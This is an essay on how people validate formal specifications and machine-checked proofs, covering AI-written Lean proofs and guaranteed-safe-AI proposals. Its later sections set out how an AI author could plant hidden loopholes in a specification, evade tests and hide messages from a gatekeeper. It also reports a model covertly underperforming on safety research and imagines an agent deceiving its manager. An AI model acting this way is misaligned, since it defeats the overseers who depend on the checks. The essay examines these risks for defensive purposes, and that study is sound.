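- A bound on the effect of pressure depends on one quantity in the paper and on two in the Lean code. The Lean proof also reaches its bound by a different method.

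Lean accepted the whole proof, so the weaker lemma in it must be strong enough to prove the theorem. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or use its version of the lemma elsewhere, since no machine has checked that version. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each difference in little more than three minutes after Bastounis and colleagues told it which result worried them, so AI may be able to help with such comparisons.

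A formal proof should sometimes differ from the published one. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof of the classification had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and proved the theorem another way. A strict translation of the published argument would have failed at that point.

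Readers still need to check the statement of each main theorem, because the titles of OpenAI's two papers omit a large difference between the results. Both titles include the phrase "finite time blowup", but Hales describes the Navier–Stokes result as blow-up with forcing, which means that an outside force acts on the fluid, while Bastounis and colleagues describe the Euler result as unforced.

### An impossibility result and its limits

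Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. Their proof uses an imaginary textbook with an infinite, numbered list of polynomials. For polynomial number *e*, the textbook defines *n*ₑ as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

*p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. It then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1.

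The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n*ₑ exists. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, setting *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 solves the equation for every *n*, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution. A Lean version can compile anyway, because Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes *r*ₑ equal to 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4. A similar default value caused the published specification for finding an item in a list to accept a wrong answer.

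A faithful translator would have to notice when *n*ₑ does not exist and refuse to translate. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if there are at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can do this correctly for every polynomial on the list, even an algorithm that is given correct answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Because they can make the example harder without limit, they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

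The proof is about infinitely many cases at once, and it does not imply that any particular statement is hard to check. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the question can be answered in one line. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers often prove that a particular program does. The result gives no reason to think that an expert couldn't check the headline statement of the Navier–Stokes proof.

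The result also applies only to a translator that must always give a definite answer. A translator without this requirement could reply "unknown", or could write "if such an *n* exists" into the formal statement, where a reader would see it. Human translators face the same limit, and mathematicians manage by handling individual cases as they arise.

A failure at Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is difficult in practice. In spring 2026, Meta's researchers said they had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 Lean declarations. They had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. One Lean user who looked at the results wrote that Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but that none of them was accurate. Another found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly what was already in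 Mathlib. These were online forum comments about individual books, but they identified serious faults that the AI checks had missed.

No direct reply to Bastounis and colleagues seems to have appeared. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post from the same month, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, even though they find most of the paper incomprehensible. They also say that many of the papers in OpenAI's later release diverge from their Lean code, some significantly. Both views are consistent with the findings of Bastounis and colleagues. Confidence in the theorem comes from its statement and the Lean proof, with very little from the paper.

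### A committee reads the Yang–Mills statement

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI proved that a version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object and brought the proof to a committee of five experts. This statement is much harder to judge than Fermat's Last Theorem, because a reader has to decide whether a long list of formal conditions describes the theory that physicists mean.

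The committee therefore began by checking what the theorem meant. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 3 that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal version with the informal one.

In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's first theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The original proof was valid, so no kernel or proof attempt could have detected the weakness in the theorem's statement. People who knew what Yang–Mills theory should be had to notice it, much as they would have to think of a missing sanity lemma.

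The check took weeks, and it was controversial because the committee withheld OpenAI's material in the meantime. The committee still thinks a short delay is worthwhile so that readers receive a result together with an account of what it establishes. But it did not want to set such a policy alone, and it released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. Few theorems will have five such experts to check them, and AI systems can produce new results much faster than committees can read them.

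### The case for curated libraries

If Mathlib had already contained the sporadic groups, Axiom's statement would have been far shorter, and readers would not have had to rely on Tau Ceti. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue for building such shared libraries carefully, in reply to calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. Hales describes one project, launched in September 2026, whose leader asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of formal code.

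Much of their argument is about usefulness. They doubt that anyone will build on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and since mathematicians already believed the theorem, another proof is valuable mainly if others can build on it. Their example is a project to formalise the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. After a company produced an AI-written proof, the project's team tried to clean up the code but soon found it was less work to start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

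The argument also applies to headline statements. When many people use the same definition in different proofs, they have many chances to notice that it behaves oddly. Nobody has those chances with a definition that one AI system wrote for one theorem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a mistake in Mathlib, a shared library, could affect every result that builds on it. The same mistake in a private library would affect only one result, mainly because nobody else used the definition, and for the same reason the mistake might never be found.

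The main difficulty is that AI can write formal mathematics faster than human experts can review it. Mathlib has grown to 2.5 million lines since 2017, and Axiom's agents wrote 17 times as much in 24 days. Experts could still review the definitions if the classification is typical and definitions make up a tiny share of the code. People would then curate the definitions and leave most of the proofs to AI, which is close to what Commelin proposed in 2024.

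More people would also have to be able to read definitions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, report that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They taught their colleagues with a game in which an AI model translates a theorem into Lean twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle mistake, and the players have to find the mistake. They found the game effective but give no scores. Nobody seems to have measured how often mathematicians misread a formal statement when they don't know it contains an error.

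## Applying these practices to AI safety properties

A safety specification for an AI system may have to refer to people, money, machines or viruses, whereas the definition of a finite simple group refers only to mathematical objects. Validating a safety specification therefore also means checking it against the physical and social world. Several researchers still want developers to prove that powerful AI systems meet such specifications.

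### Proposals for provably safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements that people have specified. The AI could be impossible to understand, as long as it supplied a proof that each action it recommended was safe. A simple program called a gatekeeper would check the proof and allow the action only if the proof was valid.

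Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

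Suppose an AI controls the valves of a chemical tank. A specification that mentions only the AI's outputs can restrict the valve settings, but it can't require the tank to stay below 60 degrees. To prove anything about the temperature, the verifier needs a model of how the settings affect it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, but not by how hard each would be to validate. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and they can apply all the practices described so far. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide what some of its terms refer to. Nobody can read the definition of a term like "person" at this level, because it is a trained network, so people have to test it on examples. At level 7, the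 specification encodes everything that people might want in every context, and nobody could recognise a correct one.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas that Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

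ARIA has since narrowed the plan. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected many of the abilities the team would develop to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into software tools and cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA made these changes because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

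Ammann now directs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. According to its web page, the programme is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. The projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

The narrower aim makes validation more important. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

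### Validating the world model

A guarantee about the tank depends on four sets of outcomes. Let *R* contain everything that can really happen when the AI acts, and *W* everything that the world model allows. As before, *S* contains what the specification admits and *I* what people want. The AI is safe if

*R* ⊆ *W* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *I*

The verifier proves only the middle inclusion, *W* ⊆ *S*. If the modeled tank stays below 50 degrees and the specification requires it to stay below 60, the proof succeeds. But if a stuck valve can heat the real tank to 80 degrees and the model omits this, *R* ⊆ *W* fails and the tank can overheat despite a valid proof. If the tank's contents become dangerous at 55 degrees, *S* ⊆ *I* fails.

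A world model is dangerous when it is too strong, meaning that it rules out something that can really happen. As with a precondition that is too strong, the proof doesn't cover the cases the model leaves out. A world model that is too weak is harmless but may be useless. For example, a model that allows the tank to reach any temperature covers every real outcome, but it can't be used to prove that the tank stays below 60 degrees.

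Recordings of real behaviour are better evidence about a world model than about a specification, because they show when a formal text is too strong. However, they cover only situations that have already arisen, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create new ones.

The guarantee can also include uncertainty about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, because no proof can supply it.

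Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) recommends that a monitor compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. In one design, the AI may act only while the backup could still return the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead, which limits how much the world model must get right.

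### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious dangers. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one biological proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Another critic argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body.

Ammann replies that a guarantee can rest on the much simpler question of whether a virus can get into a human cell. A program would model each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and forbid the virus if any pair might let it in. Ammann admits that this is beyond current abilities. The rule is deliberately too strong, since it would forbid some useful gene therapies. It is also too weak as a definition of safe DNA, because a sequence could code for a poison or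 for a virus that kills crops.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark proposed having a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences, and never proposed having a machine work out which DNA is safe. The proof would show that a DNA synthesis machine can make only the sequences on the list. This specification is far easier to check than a definition of safe DNA, because anyone can test whether the machine refuses a sequence that isn't listed. But the board still has to decide which sequences are harmless, and the proof doesn't help with that decision.

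Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so accurate world models must be possible by the time such an AI exists. This doesn't show that people will be able to audit those models, because the AI's knowledge may be in a network that nobody can read. A safety guarantee also has to cover every way to fail, which requires more than finding one plan that works. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

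A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when the question is feasibility, but switch to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when the question is importance. Ammann's post partly supports this complaint. It recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The complaint applies less to ARIA's current projects, which are about security.

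The commenter also called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the proof establishes *W* ⊆ *S*, whereas the monitor checks for failures of a different inclusion, *R* ⊆ *W*. The commenter has a point about the word "guarantee", though, because it suggests that all three inclusions hold.

### An agent that makes payments

Consider a much smaller safety property. A company lets an AI agent pay its bills and wants the agent to pay only after a human has approved. An engineer formalises this as "at every payment, an approval has occurred earlier":

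always (pay ⇒ an approval has occurred earlier)

The run "approve, pay, pay" satisfies this property because an approval occurs before both payments. One approval therefore lets the agent pay any number of times.

Animation exposes the fault at the third step:

| Events so far | Events the specification allows next |
|---|---|
| none | approve |
| approve | approve, pay |
| approve, pay | approve, pay |

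In the last row, the agent has already made the payment that the human approved, but "pay" is still on the list.

A computer can also generate the run. The only two-event runs the specification allows are "approve, approve" and "approve, pay", which are both correct, so tests of that length find nothing wrong. It allows four runs of three events, including "approve, pay, pay", which has more payments than approvals. Of the 512 runs of ten events that it allows, 260 have more payments than approvals at some point, so random testing at that length would produce a bad run almost immediately.

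A tester who checks the specification with mutants, which are altered versions of a good run, will find the fault only if one of the mutants exposes it. From the good run "approve, pay", the tester could delete the approval, swap the two events or repeat the payment. The specification rejects "pay" and "pay, approve" but wrongly admits "approve, pay, pay", so its rejection score is 2/3. If the tester had left out the repeated payment, the score would have been perfect and the test would have missed the fault.

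A suitable sanity lemma is that the number of payments never exceeds the number of approvals. A proof attempt fails, and a model checker would return "approve, pay, pay" as the shortest counterexample.

People often misjudge temporal formulas, but a reviewer can find the same fault by asking, "After one approval, how many payments may the agent make?" The specification allows any number. A yes-or-no question such as "Does every payment need an approval?" would not reveal the fault.

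Comparing the formula with a second author's version reveals the fault if that author thought of repeated payments. If the second version allows only one payment per approval, a solver would return "approve, pay, pay" as a run on which the two versions differ. Back-translation could easily miss the fault, because "every payment comes after an approval" describes the formula accurately and sounds just like the request.

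All of these checks lead to a decision that only the company can make about whether one approval can cover many payments. It may want that for a monthly subscription, but here it wants a separate approval for each payment.

### Repairing the payment rule

The engineer might simply adopt the lemma as the new specification. But suppose the manager approves £20 for a stationer and the agent pays £20,000 to somebody else. There has been one approval and one payment, so payments do not exceed approvals. The repair has to match each payment *p* to an approval *m*(*p*) of its own:

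- *m*(*p*) occurred before *p*.
- *m*(*p*) names the same payee and the same amount as *p*.
- If *p* and *q* are different payments, then *m*(*p*) and *m*(*q*) are different approvals.

The lemma now follows. At any moment, each payment so far has its own earlier approval, so there are at least as many approvals as payments. The repaired specification rejects "approve, pay, pay" because the second payment has no approval of its own.

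Suppose the agent tells the manager that a £500 bill is for a printer repair that never happened. The manager approves paying £500 to the named payee, and the agent makes that payment. The payment matches the approval, so the specification allows the run. An animator would show an ordinary approval followed by an ordinary payment, and every lemma about approvals and payments would still hold. The formal checks can't find the fault because the specification has no term for what the manager believed.

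An experienced accountant might still catch it in a review by asking how the manager knows what a payment is for. The company could then require the agent to attach an invoice and a delivery record, but either might be false. Each requirement makes fraud harder, but the specification still refers only to records. To prove that the agent never misleads the manager, the company would need a world model that includes the manager's mind. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, and Ammann's post says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

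ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, describes a similar system for AI agents in general. Every message, tool call or command from the AI would have to pass through a declared series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks make the right decisions. ARIA calls such a claim "structural" rather than "semantic". For the payment agent, the proof could establish that every payment reaches the manager for approval. This is useful because an agent that could bypass the manager could make payments without having to lie.

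### Which safety properties people can check

The payment rule was easy to work with because people agree about most runs, a computer can evaluate the rule, and there are obvious lemmas to try. Other safety properties lack some or all of these advantages:

| Property | Do people agree on test cases? | Can a computer evaluate it? | A lemma to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens only files on its list | yes | yes | Shortening the list never gives the agent a new file |
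| Tiny changes to this image never change the network's answer | yes | for simpler networks | If it holds for some size of change, it holds for every smaller size |
| The AI causes no serious harm | only on clear cases | no | people dispute the candidates |

Access rules and resource limits suit these practices best. Amazon's developers could test their access-control language on huge numbers of random requests because every request has a definite answer. A limit on how much computing power an AI may use is just as easy to test if the meter is trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues list other properties that need no complex specification, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. People still have to choose who gets access, where the hardware works and what the limits are, but they can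 see what they have chosen.

Robustness of a neural network is also easy to state. Suppose a network *f* assigns a label to an image *x*. The network is robust at *x* within distance ε if, for every image *x*′,

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i* ⇒ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the definition means that no change of up to two units per pixel can alter the label. This is easy to understand, but it covers little of what people want from a vision system. For a photograph of a stop sign, it rules out a change of label caused by faint noise, but not one caused by a sticker, snow or a different camera angle. It also doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels every image a speed limit sign counts as robust.

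Requiring robustness around *every* image would force the network to give all images the same label, because a series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other. Engineers therefore state the property for selected images, so it doesn't cover most others. Omohundro adds that existing methods can prove such properties for simpler networks but are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

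It can be easier to specify the whole system than its neural parts, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend doing so. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" makes sense without mentioning images. That property depends on a world model *W* of cars, roads and people, so the difficulty moves from the specification *S* to *W*.

These practices are hardest to apply to broad properties such as "causes no serious harm". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases, so some tests would have no agreed answer.

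One way to make harm precise is to compare an action with doing nothing. Ammann mentions specifications that limit how probable a harmful outcome can be relative to that alternative. Suppose a home-care robot sees its owner collapse and doesn't call an ambulance. Compared with doing nothing, the robot has caused no harm, so the specification allows this. Most people would object, and the authors could add a duty to call for help. They would then have to decide whether the robot must also call when the owner has refused treatment, or when it is only 5 percent sure that something is wrong. Animation and test cases still help by raising such questions before the robot is in use, but they often reveal a disagreement between people that correcting the formula can't resolve.

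Developers can replace a broad property with several narrow ones. For the payment agent, "causes no serious financial harm" might become a spending limit, a list of approved payees and the matching rule. People can check all three, but together they cover less than the original property, and a capable AI may find harmful actions that all three allow. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. Publishing the three rules under the name "financial safety" would mislead people, just as a theorem's name does when it implies more than the theorem states.

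### When an AI writes the specification

ARIA's call points out that people can use AI to find proofs without trusting it, because a small kernel can check a proof no matter who or what produced it. Specifications have no equivalent of the kernel. If an AI writes a specification, people have to validate it, and most validation methods work best when the faults are accidental.

An engineer who forgets about repeated payments leaves a fault that shows up in about half of the allowed ten-event runs. An AI that wanted to leave a loophole could make it much rarer by writing the matching rule correctly but exempting payments with one particular ten-digit reference number. If tests choose reference numbers at random, a million test payments would have about a 0.01 percent chance of including the exempt number.

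The AI could also hide the loophole in a definition. Suppose it defines "payment" to exclude transfers between the company's own accounts, and lets the agent edit the list of those accounts. The matching rule looks the same, and even the lemma that payments never exceed approvals is still provable, because it uses the same definition of "payment".

In general, a check says less about a specification if the author could anticipate it:

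| Check | What an author who expects it can do |
|---|---|
| A known list of test runs | Get exactly those runs right |
| Random runs | Make the fault too rare to appear |
| A lemma that uses the author's definitions | Put the fault in a definition |
| A description by another copy of the same model | Rely on the copy to leave out the fault |
| A lemma that people wrote with their own definitions, proved for all runs | Put the fault where the lemma does not apply |

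The last check is the strongest because a proof covers rare runs as well as common ones. Trying to prove the lemma that each payment *on the bank's statement* has its own approval would expose both the reference number and the false account list.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Specifications can also be wrong without deliberate sabotage. If developers train a model to write specifications that pass a fixed set of checks, the training rewards any specification that passes, even one that doesn't match the intent. Ammann says it is an open question how much AI help people can safely use in this work, and that the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.

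Tools that help people audit specifications have the same weakness if they rely on AI. A tool that picks out edge cases saves a reviewer a lot of time, but an uncooperative AI can leave out the edge case that matters.

To restrict an untrusted AI that solves problems, Ammann suggests that the gatekeeper accept a solution only with a proof that it is correct and unique. The AI can then either give that one answer or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. This does not help if the AI also wrote the specification, because it could have written one whose only solution is bad.

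### Keeping the author and the checks apart

The simplest protection is for people to settle the statement before the AI starts work. For the payment agent, they could write all three conditions of the matching rule themselves. This is impractical for a 160-page specification, but people could still settle a few lemmas, the definitions of the most important terms, and a list of runs that the specification must forbid, such as "approve, pay, pay". A tool like Comparator, which checks that a Lean proof uses the agreed definitions, could then stop the AI from changing them.

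People can also withhold some of the tests from the author, as Misu and colleagues did with their coding agents. A withheld test is much less useful once the author learns what was in it. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, but twenty such answers can still distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities, so an author who can resubmit often enough may work out much of a hidden test set. Testers therefore need to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new tests.

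Finally, the people who check a specification should not be the ones who wrote it. ARIA's call separates "blue teams", which build and verify software, from a "red team", which attacks it, and no organisation may serve on both sides. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue teams spend the last week studying its report and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the blue teams' work from the beginning. ARIA's reason for this separation is that a specification may be incomplete and its authors may have overlooked real attacks. ARIA also asked blue-team applicants how they would make sure that the claim they prove is the one that matters in practice, and it requires blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

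A successful attack can show that a specification is too weak even if nobody can find a mistake in its text, because attackers can look for ways to do damage without asking which formula should have prevented it. But one week is short, and a failed attack may only mean that the attackers ran out of time. ARIA also expects both sides to use AI extensively. Two independent organisations could use the same model, and it might fail to report to the red team a loophole that it left in the blue team's specification.

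## Whether passing these checks amounts to understanding

A specification can pass every check described so far without anyone understanding it. An AI system could write the specification, generate the tests, choose the sanity lemmas and summarise the result in English, and a manager could approve it after reading two sentences of the summary. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) thinks engineers have become keen on verification partly because people lack an understanding of the programs that AI agents write. Verification makes up for this only if people understand the specification instead.

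### Reading, predicting and explaining

"Understanding" a specification can mean at least three abilities:

- Reading: a person can say what the text and its definitions state.
- Predicting: a person can tell whether the specification admits a case they have not seen, and can tell the specification from a near miss, a version that looks similar but means something else.
- Explaining: a person can say why the specification captures what matters.

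The Kepler conjecture shows how someone could read a formal statement without being able to predict what it allows or explain what follows from it. In its formal version, the density of a packing of spheres inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that a reader noticed in 2017 that the constant *c* could differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended statement has a single *c* for all packings. Someone who can only read the formula might miss this, because it depends on the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". Someone who can predict would see that only the weaker version, where *c* can vary, allows packings that need ever larger constants. Someone who can explain would add that the weaker version still gives the usual form of the conjecture, which concerns the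 density as the ball grows without limit, because *c*/*r* then shrinks to zero for any one packing.

Most of the practices give little evidence about the people who use them:

| Practice | What it shows about a person |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, mutants and vacuity checks | Nothing, since a computer runs them |
| Approving an AI's back-translation | That they understood the AI's English |
| Paraphrasing the text in an inspection | Reading |
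| Watching an animation | Nothing, unless they predict each step before seeing it |
| Answering the questions in an active review | Predicting, for the cases in the questions |
| Proposing a sanity lemma and saying why it should hold | Explaining |

### The argument from readable statements

Many people who rely on machine-checked proofs think that they need to understand only the statement. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, applies this to the oversight of AI: the verifier should check the answer and the human should check the question. sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, describes the purpose of a formal system as separating the validity of a result from anyone's understanding of it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

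1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The statement is short.
3. People understand the statement.
4. The statement implies what they care about.

If all four are true, people can rely on the result without understanding the solution.

The best case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof, and that nobody had written the proof out for human readers. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified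 that the statement and the proof were correct.

### Trusting the checker

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) raises three objections to this way of doing mathematics, which it calls specification, regress and utility. The regress objection concerns the first premise. Anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton add the AI model that wrote the proof, but this is a mistake, because the kernel checks every step whoever wrote it.

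No check is final, but several checks can support one another. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks run at MIT. Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 modules, and three separately written checkers accepted the proof. The compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. A false proof would have had to exploit faults in several programs written by different people. Few computer results have this much support, but multiplying the programs' separate failure rates would understate the risk of error. Faults in different programs can coincide, as they did when two kernels accepted the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

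### Short statements that are hard to understand

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that specifications of real software were often about as large as the software itself. They gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Theorem statements, by contrast, are usually much shorter than their proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 and found that the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements.

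But a short statement may still need an expert reader. The statements of those ten results relied on 218 definitions written specially for them. One result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to which certain infinite groups are determined by an algebra built from each of them. The statement of this result takes 223 lines, with 22 special definitions. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample failed one of the conjecture's conditions. Others disputed the critique, and some people asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a specialist had read the statement and reported what it meant. OpenAI's records listed the review as the work of AI agents.

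Reading the statement would have settled more than Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. They report that the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the kernel works correctly, the groups in the formal proof meet the condition. A specialist would still have to judge the other definitions, one of which may cover fewer cases than the usual version.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that mathematicians used to check a statement in passing while they read its proof, because they could not follow the argument without knowing what it was about. When only a kernel checks the proof, checking the statement becomes a separate job that somebody has to remember to do.

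Even experts can overlook an odd case. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, and an early formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude that point. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. According to Fukui, Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the problem, and Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98. The current statement excludes *s* = 1 anyway. Finding the problem took prediction as well as reading, because somebody had to ask what the formula implied at *s* = 1. The capture-the-flag experiment showed that novices can do much worse, even with short texts.

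### From the statement to what people care about

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what people want. Someone who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof needs only to know that it is true. DeMillo and Lipton's utility objection is that mathematicians mainly want ideas they can reuse, and that an unreadable proof gives them only one bit of information, verified or not verified. "Correctness is not comprehension," they write. That bit can be very useful, since every theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now holds without the assumption, but it does not supply the ideas. Fukui calls this lack an "understanding debt", because people can apply a method to a new problem only if somebody understands why it works. Mathematicians have started to reduce it, and five days after the release, a rewrite had cut the proof to 112,827 lines.

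With software, people care about what a physical machine does. The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about running programs, whose behaviour depends on physical causes. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter in reply, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

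Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), gives a more useful answer. A correctness proof is about a mathematical model of a computer, and it applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits. Nobody can prove that the model fits, but experience can justify believing that it does, as it does wherever people apply mathematics. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most. Models of people, economies or viruses are much worse, so Fetzer's objection is stronger against a proof that an AI system is safe in the world than against a proof about a sorting program.

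### Proof as a social process

The 1979 paper also makes a broader objection. De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to other mathematicians, who restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it and connect it with other fields. In their view, this process, not formal logic, produces confidence in a theorem. Verifications cannot go through it because nobody wants to read them, so people believe them "blindly" or not at all.

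Some of their own examples show the weakness of the social process. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once obtained contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in either. A third group's proof then supported the Americans. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years, although any mathematician could read it. A proof assistant would have rejected both faulty proofs if somebody had been able to formalise them.

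De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever report "VERIFIED" for a complex real program. In 2026 DeMillo and Lipton similarly predicted that provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, but Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits it with excellent observations but thinks it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and using its most naive form. One observation that still holds is that a proof of a program is valuable only if the program and its specification have independent origins. They don't when one AI model writes both, which is now a practical problem. Acceptance of a proof is also still partly social. Experts wrote and vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in public, years before Alpöge's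 proof, and dozens of people then compiled the proof on their own machines.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a more personal objection. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes such claims, but wouldn't say he *knows* them until he has studied them and convinced himself. His description is accurate for most people, who have not run the checks and could not judge the definitions if they had. But anyone with a big enough computer can repeat Lean's checks, while most authorities can't be checked that way. Mathematicians also relied on authority long before Lean. For example, no referee ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Friedman's standard suits someone who wants to understand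 a theorem, but it is too strict for someone who only needs to rely on one.

### When a group understands but no member does

The classification also shows how shared understanding can fail. When nobody grasps the whole, everyone can assume that somebody else has dealt with a missing part. According to Fukui, mathematicians announced the classification as complete in 1983, although nobody had yet proved the part about "quasithin" groups. Aschbacher and Smith supplied that proof only in 2004, and it ran to over 1,200 pages.

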